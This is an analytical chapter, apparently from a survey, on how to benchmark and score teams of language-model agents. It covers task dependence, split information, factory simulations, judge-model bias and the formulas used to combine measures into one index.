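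Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, varied the dependence between tasks on purpose. Teams of one to five agents wrote 20 small functions for each of three coding projects. In the parallel version, 18 functions were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before, and in the serial version 16 did. The researchers compared the speedups with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the most that extra processors can help. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, then s workers can speed it up by at most

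S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With five agents, the formula gives a speedup of 3.6 for the parallel version (p = 0.9), 1.7 for the mixed one (p = 0.5) and 1.2 for the serial one (p = 0.2). When a program assigned the functions in advance, speedups followed that order. On serial projects, teams worked 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that only one agent works during the serial part. In the mixed version, one agent could write the chain while a second wrote the ten independent functions. If all the functions took equally long, this would give a speedup of 2, but the formula allows only 1.33 for two agents.

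Speedup also depended on how the team divided the work. Across all versions, the median speedup was 1.36 when functions were assigned in advance and 0.88 when agents chose their own, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents in self-organised teams overwrote each other's files and started functions too early, but they lost less time waiting for slow teammates because a free agent could take over unfinished work. The comparison may overstate the self-organised teams' speedup, because only they had runs that hit the time limit, and the researchers repeated or excluded those runs. Mieczkowski and colleagues call assignment in advance centralised, but a program that knew all the dependencies made the assignments, whereas an agent acting as coordinator would have to work them out. They also measured speed, and relied on the agents to report when a function was finished.

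The effect of the number of tools is harder to assess. Kim and colleagues argue that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. But the decentralised team gained 5.6% on Workbench, which has the most tools of their six benchmarks. The centralised team lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest, and they attribute this loss to having too few tools to justify a coordinator. The six benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of tools, and the effect loses statistical significance once Kim and colleagues account for having only six benchmarks. A better test would keep the tasks the same and add tools that the tasks don't require.

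Teams also help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the limit at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Their SWE-bench results, which use the same tasks for every model, illustrate this. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, solved one of the 20 tasks alone and between five and seven in teams. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, solved 16 alone and between 12 and 16 in teams. Part of this pattern could be due to chance. If a single agent happens to do badly on the 20 tasks, its baseline will be too low and every team's gain will look too large. Measuring the baseline on one set of tasks and the gain on another would remove this bias. A low baseline is also not enough to make a team worthwhile, as the centralised team's loss on Terminal-Bench shows.

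### Split information and workload

In some tasks, no agent starts with all the information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, each of which saw only its own part. At Level I, the agents had to combine partial results, for example to find the largest number. At Level II, each agent mostly needed data from its neighbours, and at Level III, any agent might need data from any other, as in sorting a long list. The agents exchanged direct messages, broadcast to everyone or used shared files. The table shows the percentage of agents that submitted the correct answer.

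| Model and level | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Level I | 62.9 | **69.7** | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Level II | **39.9** | 34.5 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Level III | 11.5 | **14.7** | 9.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Level I | **34.9** | 19.6 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Level II | **18.5** | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Level III | 7.5 | **9.7** | 9.1 |

Which communication method works best depends on both the level and the model. The reversals are larger on individual problems. With DeepSeek-V3.1, shared files scored 63% on balancing loads, compared with 3% for direct messages, but on picking out the largest few values, shared files scored 21% and direct messages 67%. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

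They also gave one agent all the data. With GPT-OSS-120B, this agent beat the teams at every level and every size. It scored 96.7% at Level I, compared with 82.0% for a team of two, and 80.0% at Level III, compared with 41.0%. When the data was large enough for 50 agents, its Level III score fell to 26.7%, and the teams scored zero. These results count against splitting up data that one agent could read. They matter less to a group of hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records, for example, because they cannot give one agent all the data. Such a group needs a suite with split information, and the useful comparison is between teams.

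The value of an organisation can also depend on how busy its agents are. In firefighting simulations from 2015, Corkill, Garant and Lesser, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Agent Organizations*, had four call centres each direct six fire brigades. In the organised version, each centre gave priority to fires in its own part of the city, while in the other, all four were responsible for the whole city and had to settle who would fight which fire. Organisation helped most at about 2.2 new fires per time step, close to the limit of what the brigades could handle. With few fires, the brigades coped either way, and with far too many, neither version could save the city. When the number of brigades was doubled, organisation helped most at about 2.7 new fires per time step. It also helped most at moderate workloads in a second system, in which 100 agents learned to route tasks through a network.

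Workload could reverse a ranking as well as shrink a difference. Corkill and colleagues tested a single centre in charge of all 24 brigades, which became less effective once it used more than six at a time. With few fires, it did better than four centres because it had nobody to negotiate with, but above about one fire per time step it did worse. Testing only one workload would not have revealed the reversal.

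### What a fixed suite gains and loses

Giving every organisation the same tasks makes the results comparable and the comparison more precise. Suppose one organisation solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 50. If they worked on different random samples, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be about 7.0 points. If they worked on the same 100 tasks, with 15 solved only by the first and 5 only by the second, it would be about 4.4 points. Tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out, so differences in task difficulty no longer add noise.

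Tasks on which every organisation scores the same cancel out, so they don't help show which organisation is better. In Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3.1, all three ways of communicating scored 0% on seven of the 30 problems, 100% on one and 17% on another. These nine problems add to the cost of running the benchmark without affecting the ranking. This matters for organisations in particular because, as the firefighting simulations suggest, their differences show most clearly when the work is near the limit of what the agents can do.

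As models improve, more tasks go from too hard to too easy, until the suite is saturated, with every organisation scoring near the top. Kim and colleagues expect that models may eventually solve tasks such as those in SWE-bench in a single step, without the repeated searching and testing that agents do now. The ranking can change well before the suite is saturated. Results for teams on the same 20 tasks were opposite with GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3 Flash, so teams may outscore a single agent with this year's model and score lower with next year's. Replacing easy tasks with harder ones restores the differences between organisations, but the new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the evaluator reruns the old organisations on the new tasks.

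Leakage is a related problem. Once a suite is public, its tasks and answers can end up in the data used to train later models, which may then remember a solution instead of working it out. This raises scores and can also distort the comparison, because a team has little to add if, for example, a single agent remembers how a software fault was fixed. Leakage is especially damaging when the design depends on what each agent does not know. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each receive half of the evidence for a question and have to share what they know. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset from 2018, and an agent that remembers the answer does not need its partner. Evaluators can check for this by giving each agent its half of the evidence and no partner. If either agent still answers correctly, the question does not test teamwork.

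One remedy is to generate new tasks. For each of their 30 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that produces random data and the correct answer, and Chu and colleagues generate the calendars for their meeting-scheduling tasks similarly. Every organisation can receive the same data within one edition of the benchmark, which preserves the paired comparison, and the next edition can use new data. Generating tasks works well for sorting numbers but is much harder for financial research or software faults. It also does not stop developers from tuning an organisation to the kind of problem the program produces.

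Fresh data does not widen a suite's coverage either. Kim and colleagues used 20 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen at random, and the first 20 of 86 in Terminal-Bench, which may not be typical of the rest. They acknowledge that their six benchmarks leave out robots, tasks with several users and long-running work. Mieczkowski and colleagues' tasks all came with their dependencies listed, whereas a team on a real project often has to discover them. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would make the averages more precise but would not fill these gaps.

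### Equal weights, expected use and results by type

Equal weighting can mean giving the same weight to each benchmark or to each task, and the choice changes which organisation ranks first in Kim and colleagues' results. Finance Agent has 50 tasks and the other three main benchmarks have 100 each, so weighting tasks equally gives Finance Agent half the weight of each of the others.

| Weighting | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
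|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark equal | 0.466 | 0.463 | **0.488** |
| Each task equal | **0.483** | 0.439 | 0.471 |

The number of tasks in a benchmark usually reflects what was available or affordable, so it is a poor basis for deciding a ranking. The same problem occurs within a suite. Chu and colleagues' question set has 200 simple questions and 100 complex ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, making the two agents use a fixed message format had practically no effect on the simple questions (59.0 with the format, 59.5 without) but greatly improved the score on the complex ones (48.5 with, 33.8 without). The overall gain was 4.6 points, but it would have been 7.1 if the two kinds of question had been weighted equally.

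Weights based on expected use are easier to defend, because they tie the average to a purpose. Suppose a company's work consists only of tasks like those in Finance Agent and PlanCraft, and financial research makes up a share w. The centralised team gains 0.282 on the first kind and loses 0.286 on the second, so it beats the single agent if

0.282w > 0.286(1 − w),

which means w must be above 50.4%. A company that does 80% financial research can choose the team with some confidence, even if its estimate of the share is off by ten points. A company near 50% cannot, because a small change in its workload would reverse the choice. The drawback is that such an average serves only users with a similar mix of work. A public benchmark has many kinds of users, and the organisation that suits most of them may not suit any particular one.

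Reporting results by type of task avoids the need to choose weights. It also helps users see where they could use different organisations for different work. Picking the best of the three organisations for each of Kim and colleagues' four main benchmarks would give an average of 0.553, compared with 0.488 for using the decentralised team on all four. The true advantage would be somewhat smaller, because this method picks the winners after seeing the scores and assumes that the user can tell in advance which type a task belongs to. Splitting the results also bases each score on fewer tasks. With 20 tasks, Kim and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals typically extend 20 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish between most organisations.

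Benchmark designers who publish a single average can print the results by type beside it, state the weights and let readers enter their own. They can also repeat the calculation leaving out one type at a time, as in the second table above. For Kim and colleagues' data, that table would show that the decentralised team ranks first only if Finance Agent is included.

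## Measuring what a team of agents did

Some component measures describe the outcome of a run, such as whether the team completed the task and what it cost. Others describe the process, such as how many messages the agents sent or how often they repeated each other's work. Nearly all these measures are hard to interpret when a team leaves work unfinished, because a team that stops early uses less energy, sends fewer messages and breaks fewer rules. DESBench, the factory benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, contains an extreme case of this problem.

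### The DESBench factory

The simulated factory has five areas and twelve work cells. Ten jobs pass through it, each with four operations in a fixed order. Machines break down, queues fill up, moving a job between cells takes time, and there are budgets for energy and carbon. The simulation jumps from event to event. When an event requires a decision, the responsible agent receives a summary of what it can see and a numbered list of permitted actions. It replies with only the number of its chosen action.

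Wang and colleagues compare four forms of organisation. In the centralised form, the plant agent sends each job directly to a cell. In the hierarchical form, each job goes through an area's agent and the cell must accept it, while in the holonic form the cell may refuse. The heterarchical form works like a market in which cells bid for jobs through a mediator.

They built each form in two agent frameworks, LangGraph and AgentScope, and ran it with GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.5. Each of the 24 combinations went through three scenarios with ten random seeds each, where a seed fixes the chance events in a run. That makes 30 runs per combination, and the main results give the average of fifteen measures:

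| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Makespan (simulated time when the run ends), lateness of finished jobs, number of finished jobs |
| Constraints | Number of violations, size of energy overshoot, duration of energy overshoot, total energy |
| Coordination | Decision steps, messages, decisions by the model, decisions by a fallback rule |
| Robustness | Share of runs cut short, unfinished jobs, unfinished operations, lateness of unfinished jobs |

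The simulator cuts a run short if it reaches a time limit, gets into a deadlock or stops making progress.

### The shortest makespan and the fewest finished jobs

The next table shows some of the results for LangGraph. The last column is the makespan divided by the number of finished jobs.

| Model and form | Makespan | Jobs finished | Runs cut short | Violations | Messages | Time per finished job |
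|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, centralised | 78.2 | 9.8 | 3% | 32.4 | 118.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4, hierarchical | 66.5 | 9.2 | 13% | 57.2 | 115.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4, heterarchical | 64.4 | 10.0 | 0% | 57.7 | 471.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, holonic | 25.9 | 2.8 | 93% | 5.3 | 90.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, centralised | 75.4 | 10.0 | 0% | 32.7 | 120.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, hierarchical | 62.0 | 9.7 | 7% | 54.7 | 118.4 | 6.4 |
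| Gemini-3-Flash, heterarchical | 62.5 | 9.8 | 3% | 55.7 | 244.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, holonic | 58.3 | 9.0 | 27% | 51.0 | 118.8 | 6.5 |

The holonic form with GPT-5.4 finished only 2.8 of the ten jobs, and the simulator cut 93% of its runs short. Yet its makespan was a third of the centralised form's, and it came first among the four GPT-5.4 forms on eight of the fifteen measures, including energy, violations and messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its makespan is low partly because it finished so few jobs, and they warn against comparing organisations on a single measure.

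Dividing by the number of finished jobs reverses the result. The holonic form then needs the most time per job, and about 1,500 kWh of energy compared with 1,250 for the centralised form. When many runs are cut short, the benchmark's appendix recommends adding the lateness of unfinished jobs to that of finished ones. This correction does not work here, as the holonic form still looks far better, at 48.4 compared with 257.3 for the centralised form. This is probably because a run that ends at time 26 stops before most of its unfinished jobs are due.

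The distortion can also go the other way. In a smaller factory with three areas and nine cells, the holonic form with GPT-5.4 had the longest makespan of the four, 91.5 against 54.7 for the centralised form, although it again finished the fewest jobs. Its runs went on for a long time before the simulator stopped them. A safer measure would be the share of jobs finished by the same fixed time for every organisation, because stopping early could not improve it.

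For anyone considering a holonic organisation, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of form. The holonic form finished 9.0 jobs with Gemini-3-Flash and 2.8 with GPT-5.4, while all four forms finished between 9.0 and 10.0 jobs with Gemini-3-Flash. This complicates Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the form of organisation is the main source of variation and that differences between models are usually secondary. Their conclusion holds fairly well for makespan in the other three forms, and they do note that local autonomy amplifies the differences between models.

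They also credit the holonic form with the best record on constraints, and suggest this is because agents acting locally are cautious. With Gemini-3-Flash, the holonic form finished most of its work and had 51.0 violations, close to the hierarchical form's 54.7. Its good record with GPT-5.4 therefore probably reflects how little work the factory did. In the smaller factory, the holonic and hierarchical forms with Gemini-3-Flash and LangGraph had identical values on all fifteen measures. The simplest explanation is that no cell ever refused a job, which would make the two forms the same procedure in practice. This could be detected if the benchmark recorded how often agents use each of their decision rights.

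### Success and partial credit

Researchers usually judge success by a yes-or-no test of the final result, but the test varies even for software. The developers of ChatDev, a well-known agent team, reported that 88% of its programs ran, while the developers of MetaGPT, another well-known team, reported 41%. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* that they used different benchmarks and metrics, so the figures do not show which team is better.

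A test of the final result also does not measure how the team reached it. In *CoCoBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to four simulated robots do 897 household tasks, such as loading a cabinet and then closing it. A run succeeded if every goal was met at the end. They separately recorded whether the team's plan was legal, which broadly means that the agents followed the rules for working together. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 63.1% of runs succeeded but only 47.2% had legal plans, so at least a quarter of the successful runs must have included an illegal step. With Claude Opus 4.8, more runs had legal plans (96.3%) than succeeded (78.5%).

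Partial credit distinguishes a team that nearly finished from one that achieved nothing, but the score depends on which unit of work is counted. The holonic factory with GPT-5.4 finished 28% of its jobs but about 42% of its operations. Counting operations makes sense if someone else can complete the half-made products, but it gives the factory credit for waste if those products are worthless.

For open-ended tasks, designers often define milestones. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, have a language model watch each run, decide which milestones the team has reached and record which agents contributed. If agent j contributed to n_j of M milestones and the team has N agents, the score is

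KPI = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N) / (N × M).

Suppose a team reaches all ten milestones of a task, each through the work of one agent. A single agent scores 10/(1 × 10) = 1, while a team of five scores 10/(5 × 10) = 0.2. The team of five could raise its score to 1 by having every agent contribute to every milestone, so duplicated work scores higher than divided work. When Zhu, Du and colleagues increased the team from one agent to seven on research tasks, the KPI fell. They attributed this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but the formula alone could produce such a fall. A simpler score, the share of milestones that any agent reached, would not depend on team size in this way.

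### Cost, delay and messages

An average cost can hide failures if it covers only successful runs. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, tested LATTE, an organisation in which a lead agent and four workers maintain a shared graph of subtasks, and workers can add subtasks and claim those that are ready. The researchers compared LATTE with a leader that assigns work to four workers, a decentralised team of five, a version of LATTE with a fixed graph, and MetaGPT, a pipeline with roles such as architect and engineer. They ran each organisation ten times on every combination of three tasks and two models.

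On the debugging task, successful runs used a similar number of tokens on average, 236,000 for MetaGPT and 227,000 for LATTE, but MetaGPT's accuracy was 32% and LATTE's was 100%. The researchers therefore also report an expected cost, which takes into account how many runs finished. For example, if each run uses 100,000 tokens and half of all runs finish, a user who repeats failed runs will use an average of 200,000 tokens per finished task. This assumes that the user can recognise a failed run. If a team confidently delivers a wrong answer, the token count does not include the consequences of the error.

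Delay can mean simulated time or real time. In DESBench, the simulated clock stops while agents make decisions. The heterarchical form took 331 decision steps and the centralised form took 118, but the extra steps added nothing to the makespan. In a real factory, they might hold up production. Averages can also understate delay, because one slow agent may keep the rest waiting. In the LATTE study, subtasks took an average of 39 seconds with LATTE and 76 with the fixed graph, but the slowest 5% took at least 130 seconds with LATTE and 294 with the fixed graph.

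A team's message count depends on how a message is defined. DESBench counts entries in a protocol, such as an assignment, whereas agents writing software send each other paragraphs. LATTE teams sent 35% fewer messages per task than leader–worker teams (20.4 against 31.4), but only 15% fewer characters. LATTE's average message was therefore longer, at about 2,080 characters against 1,590, although Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues describe its messages as leaner. The number of tokens that agents read and write is a better guide to cost.

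### Violations and recovery from failure

There are at least three ways to measure violations of a limit: how often a team exceeds it, by how much and for how long. Organisations can rank differently on each. With GPT-5.4 on LangGraph, the heterarchical factory had nearly twice as many violations as the centralised one, but its total energy overshoot was smaller (10,541 against 14,472). Frequency matters more if each violation brings a fine, and size matters more if the excess energy itself causes the harm. Neither measure would be adequate for a rule that a team must never break, such as a safety rule.

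A low violation rate may also come from inactivity. Chen and colleagues scored how well agents shared a single knife. Their score is the share of attempts to use the knife that did not collide with another agent's, multiplied by a penalty for taking longer than a reference plan. Cosmos3-Nano-16B, a small model designed for robots, scored 0.86 out of 1 but completed only 1.7% of these tasks. The formula gives no credit for finishing, so a team can score well by making a few attempts without collisions and then failing. Chen and colleagues say the score and the success rate have to be read together.

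Recovery is often measured by counting how often a team uses its repair procedures. Lead agents in LATTE took a stalled subtask away from a worker in 36% of runs and requested an extra check in 19%. These counts don't measure whether the procedures helped. Runs with an extra check took an average of 18.1 rounds to pass the tests, compared with 8.1 for runs without one, most likely because leads requested checks on harder runs.

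The share of failures from which a team recovers is a better measure, but it can still favour a careless organisation that creates many small failures and repairs most of them over a careful one that has only a few serious failures. Evaluators can avoid this by causing the same failures in every organisation, for example by stopping one worker halfway through a task. DESBench's machine breakdowns come close to this, but in one of the three scenarios they depend on how heavily the machines are loaded, so an organisation that keeps its machines busier may face more breakdowns.

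### Whether process measures predict success

Process measures can help explain a result, but to justify rewarding them in an index, a designer needs evidence that they predict something users care about.

*MultiAgentBench* includes a coordination score, for which a language model rates the agents' communication and planning on a five-point scale. Zhu, Du and colleagues call it a good indicator of task performance because, they say, the same model had the highest coordination and task scores in three of the six scenarios. Their results show this in only two, bargaining and the deception game Werewolf. With five models, two or more matches would occur by luck about a third of the time. On coding tasks, the coordination score put the five models in exactly the reverse order of the task score:

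| Model (coding tasks) | Task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 76.2 |

The unrounded coordination scores of the two Llama 3.1 models are 67.18 and 67.24. These teams use different models but are organised the same way, so the score might still work better for comparing organisations. A little evidence suggests it does. On research tasks, the tree-shaped organisation had the lowest task score and the lowest coordination score. In CoCoBench, centralised planning beat decentralised planning on success and coordination, and decentralised teams that could communicate scored between the two on both measures.

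Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, calculate process measures with formulas instead of asking a model for a rating. They treat a team as a graph in which each agent is a node and each link carries one agent's output to another. The first measure, the information diversity score, is

IDS = Σ w_ij (1 − s_ij) / Σ w_ij,

where s_ij is the similarity between the outputs of agents i and j, based equally on shared words and on meaning, and w_ij is larger for agents with closer links. The second is the unnecessary path ratio,

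UPR = 1 − (necessary paths / all paths).

A path is a chain of linked agents, and it counts as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer. Calculating the UPR requires the answer key, so it is partly a measure of outcome. If an agent's wrong answer helps another agent notice a trap, the formula can still class the path between them as unnecessary. One of the four agents in these teams had instructions to propose plausible wrong solutions, which tends to raise both measures.

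Lee and colleagues tested four versions of the team, with different links between the agents, on five sets of mathematics questions with two models, giving ten comparisons. The most accurate version had the highest diversity in four comparisons and tied for the highest in a fifth. The counts were the same for the lowest UPR. Picking a version at random would find the most accurate one in 2.5 of the ten comparisons on average, so neither measure is a strong guide to accuracy. On one set, a team answered 87% of questions correctly although the formula classed 97% of its paths as unnecessary.

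Lee and colleagues argue that process measures detect waste that accuracy misses. On one set of school mathematics problems, two versions had similar accuracy, 85.6% and 87.4%, but unnecessary path ratios (UPRs) of 0.40 and 0.08. Yet the version with the lower UPR used only 3% fewer input tokens and 14% fewer output tokens. Counting tokens is a more direct way to find waste.

Diversity measures seem to measure diversity. In 87% of comparisons in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one measure matched five experts' judgements of which set of ideas was more varied. But variety is not always useful. *MASCOT* (2026) notes that agents whose statements do not overlap may be complementing each other or may have drifted off topic.

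The LATTE study measures duplicated and conflicting work more concretely, by looking at what agents did to shared files.

| Measure per run | LATTE | Leader–worker | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites of a colleague's earlier work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Simultaneous edits to the same function | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Characters written but absent from the final product | 5,236 | 45,436 | 78,062 |
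| Average share of rounds in which agents were active | 48.7% | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

The number of conflicts does not predict how the teams rank on accuracy. LATTE had the fewest conflicts and the highest accuracy, but the decentralised team had more conflicts than the leader–worker team and was slightly more accurate. An overwrite can destroy a colleague's work or correct a mistake in it, and discarded text may be an early draft that led to a better one. An evaluator could distinguish harmful overwrites from corrections by running the tests before and after each overwrite and counting only those that made the program worse.

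For some process measures, it is unclear whether a higher or lower value is better. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues treat LATTE's idle rounds as a benefit, because an agent that the program does not call uses no tokens. Lee and colleagues list idle agents among the inefficiencies they want to expose. Both views are reasonable, since idleness saves money when there is nothing to do but wastes time when the idle agent could have taken work from a busy one.

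Another approach compares a team's pattern of collaboration with patterns known to work well. *ForestBench* (2026) scores the similarity between a run's graph and a set of reference graphs, so it needs no judge model. This suits a designer who wants to see where a team departed from a proven method. It is a risky basis for ranking organisations, because one that succeeds in a new way will score low for not resembling the references.

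### Grading by judge models

A program can check whether a repaired function passes its tests, but not whether a business report is useful. To grade work like the report, many benchmarks use a language model, called a judge model. Judges are cheap and fast, but their verdicts also depend on features unrelated to quality. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists biases that include preferences for longer answers, for answers shown first and for the judge's own writing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

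*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of answers affects model judges and whether they prefer answers from related models. The judges came from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and none graded its own answers. Every judge compared the same pairs of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. In 55.4% of cases, the verdict changed when the order was reversed. Counting a changed verdict as a tie removes the advantage of coming first, but also discards any real preference the judge had between the two answers.

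Preference for related models is harder to measure, since a judge may favour its own family's answers only because they are better. To separate preference from quality, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from a judge's own family was much easier for it to predict.

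How much these biases matter depends on what differs between the organisations. If they all run on the same model, a judge's preference for that model's family should raise all their scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. The preference can distort the ranking when one team mixes models from several families and another uses only models from the judge's family. Length and style are a greater concern, because they can vary with the organisation even when the model is the same. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, revision under a manager with authority to reject work made reports much more hesitant. A judge that penalises hedging would give those reports lower scores even if the caution was justified.

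Correcting for length can remove a real advantage if a team writes longer reports because it found more relevant facts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the effect of length differed between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, and the panel of judges matched them on 57.1% of those. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched them on 42.1%. The judge models were fairly old, so current ones may do better. The two researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, which also limits how closely any judge could match them.

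That study used single answers from single models. A team may produce a long report or a transcript of hundreds of messages, and there is less evidence on how well judges grade these. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, the two human readers slightly preferred the team that the judges preferred. Zhu, Du and colleagues had two people rate each of 60 Werewolf tasks to check their coordination score. They report that the average human and machine ratings of communication differed by at most 0.38 points on the five-point scale, but their results show a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini.

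| Communication rating | People | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| Difference | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The people rated the two models nearly equal, while the judge rated them a full point apart. Even a small error can change a ranking if it affects one organisation and not the others. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, the two teams were 0.10 points apart on usefulness, so a judge that overrated one team's style by that much would account for the entire difference. Evaluators should therefore have people grade a sample of outputs from every organisation, without knowing which organisation produced them, and publish the judge's average error for each one.

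## Combining the measures into one index

To combine quality, cost, delay and violations into one index, a benchmark's designers have to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Any formula for the index contains such exchange rates, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Statisticians faced the same problem when they began to rank countries on qualities such as competitiveness and sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two schools of thought. Aggregators believe that a single summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts attention. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

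### Five formulas

The hypothetical company's report-writing task can be used to compare the main formulas. The centralised team passed 90% of the quality checks, using 600,000 tokens and 15 minutes. The pipeline passed 80%, using 300,000 tokens and 30 minutes.

The company used a weighted sum:

I = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Here I is the index, x_k is measure k rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and w_k is its weight. The weights add up to 1. This formula assumes a constant exchange rate between measures. With weights of 0.6 for quality and 0.2 for time, a gain of 0.3 on time always makes up for a loss of 0.1 on quality, however low the quality is. An index has compensation when a good value on one measure can make up for a bad value on another.

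A second formula subtracts a penalty for cost from quality:

I = Q − μC

Q is quality, C is cost in dollars or tokens, and μ is the amount of quality worth giving up to save one unit of cost. The exchange rate is again constant, but it's easier to judge because cost stays in its original unit. In Vals AI's test of web development, for example, the team scored 3.4 points more than the single agent and cost $98 more. If time does not matter, the team ranks above the single agent only for a buyer who values one extra point at more than about $29.

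A third formula divides success by relative cost:

I = S / (C / C_0)

The index divides the success rate S by the relative cost C/C_0, where C is the organisation's cost and C_0 is the cost of a baseline. An organisation that costs twice as much as another must therefore succeed twice as often to get the same score. One that solves 10% of tasks at a tenth of the baseline's cost ties with one that solves every task at the baseline's cost. Few users would consider the two equal if a failed task has serious consequences.

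The weighted geometric mean multiplies the measures:

I = x_1^w_1 × x_2^w_2 × … × x_n^w_n

The geometric mean balances percentage changes in the measures rather than changes in points. With the company's weights, a rise of about 3% in the time score offsets a 1% fall in quality. A low score becomes harder to offset as it approaches zero, and a score of zero can't be offset at all. With two equally weighted measures, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

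Finally, a designer can set hard limits, exclude every organisation that breaks one, and rank the rest by a single measure. Good results elsewhere cannot make up for breaking a limit, and staying well inside one earns no credit. This method suits absolute rules, such as a ban on releasing confidential data. It works less well for a 20-minute time limit, because a few seconds of random delay could exclude the best organisation.

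| Formula | Centralised | Pipeline | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6 quality, 0.2 tokens, 0.2 time) | 0.77 | 0.72 | Centralised |
| Quality minus 0.02 per 100,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.74 | Centralised |
| Quality divided by relative tokens (pipeline = 1) | 0.45 | 0.80 | Pipeline |
| Geometric mean with the same weights | 0.74 | 0.71 | Centralised |
| At most 20 minutes, then quality | 0.90 | Excluded | Centralised |
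| At most 500,000 tokens, then quality | Excluded | 0.80 | Pipeline |

The same two runs give either winner. In the second row, a penalty above 0.033 per 100,000 tokens would also put the pipeline first.

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises designers to decide explicitly whether a high score on one measure can compensate for a low score on another. The OECD warns that an index may then disguise serious failings in some dimensions. Suppose a team leaks confidential data in 5% of its runs, and the index gives safety a weight of 0.15 and quality a weight of 0.25. The leaks lower the team's index score by 0.0075, and a gain of three percentage points in quality offsets that loss.

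### Normalisation and new entrants

A weighted sum needs all its measures on one scale. A common method is min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

For measures where lower is better, such as cost, the numerator is max − x. The minimum and maximum often come from the organisations under comparison, so an organisation's score can depend on which others are included. In the following example, quality has a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4.

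| Organisation | Quality | Cost | Index without C | Index with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 70% | $4 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| C | 30% | $10 | – | 0.00 |

When only A and B are compared, A ranks first. Adding C puts B first, even though C is worse than B on both measures and no better than A on either. Without C, quality ranges over ten points, and B scores 0 for quality because its quality is the lower of the two. Adding C widens the range to 50 points and raises B's score to (70 − 30)/50 = 0.8. The weights stay the same, but the value of a point of quality falls from 90 cents to 18 cents.

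Fixed bounds prevent this. The company measured tokens against its limit of one million and time against its limit of 60 minutes, so adding a third organisation could not change the first two scores. The choice of bounds still affects the exchange rate, but the designer makes that choice once and can defend it.

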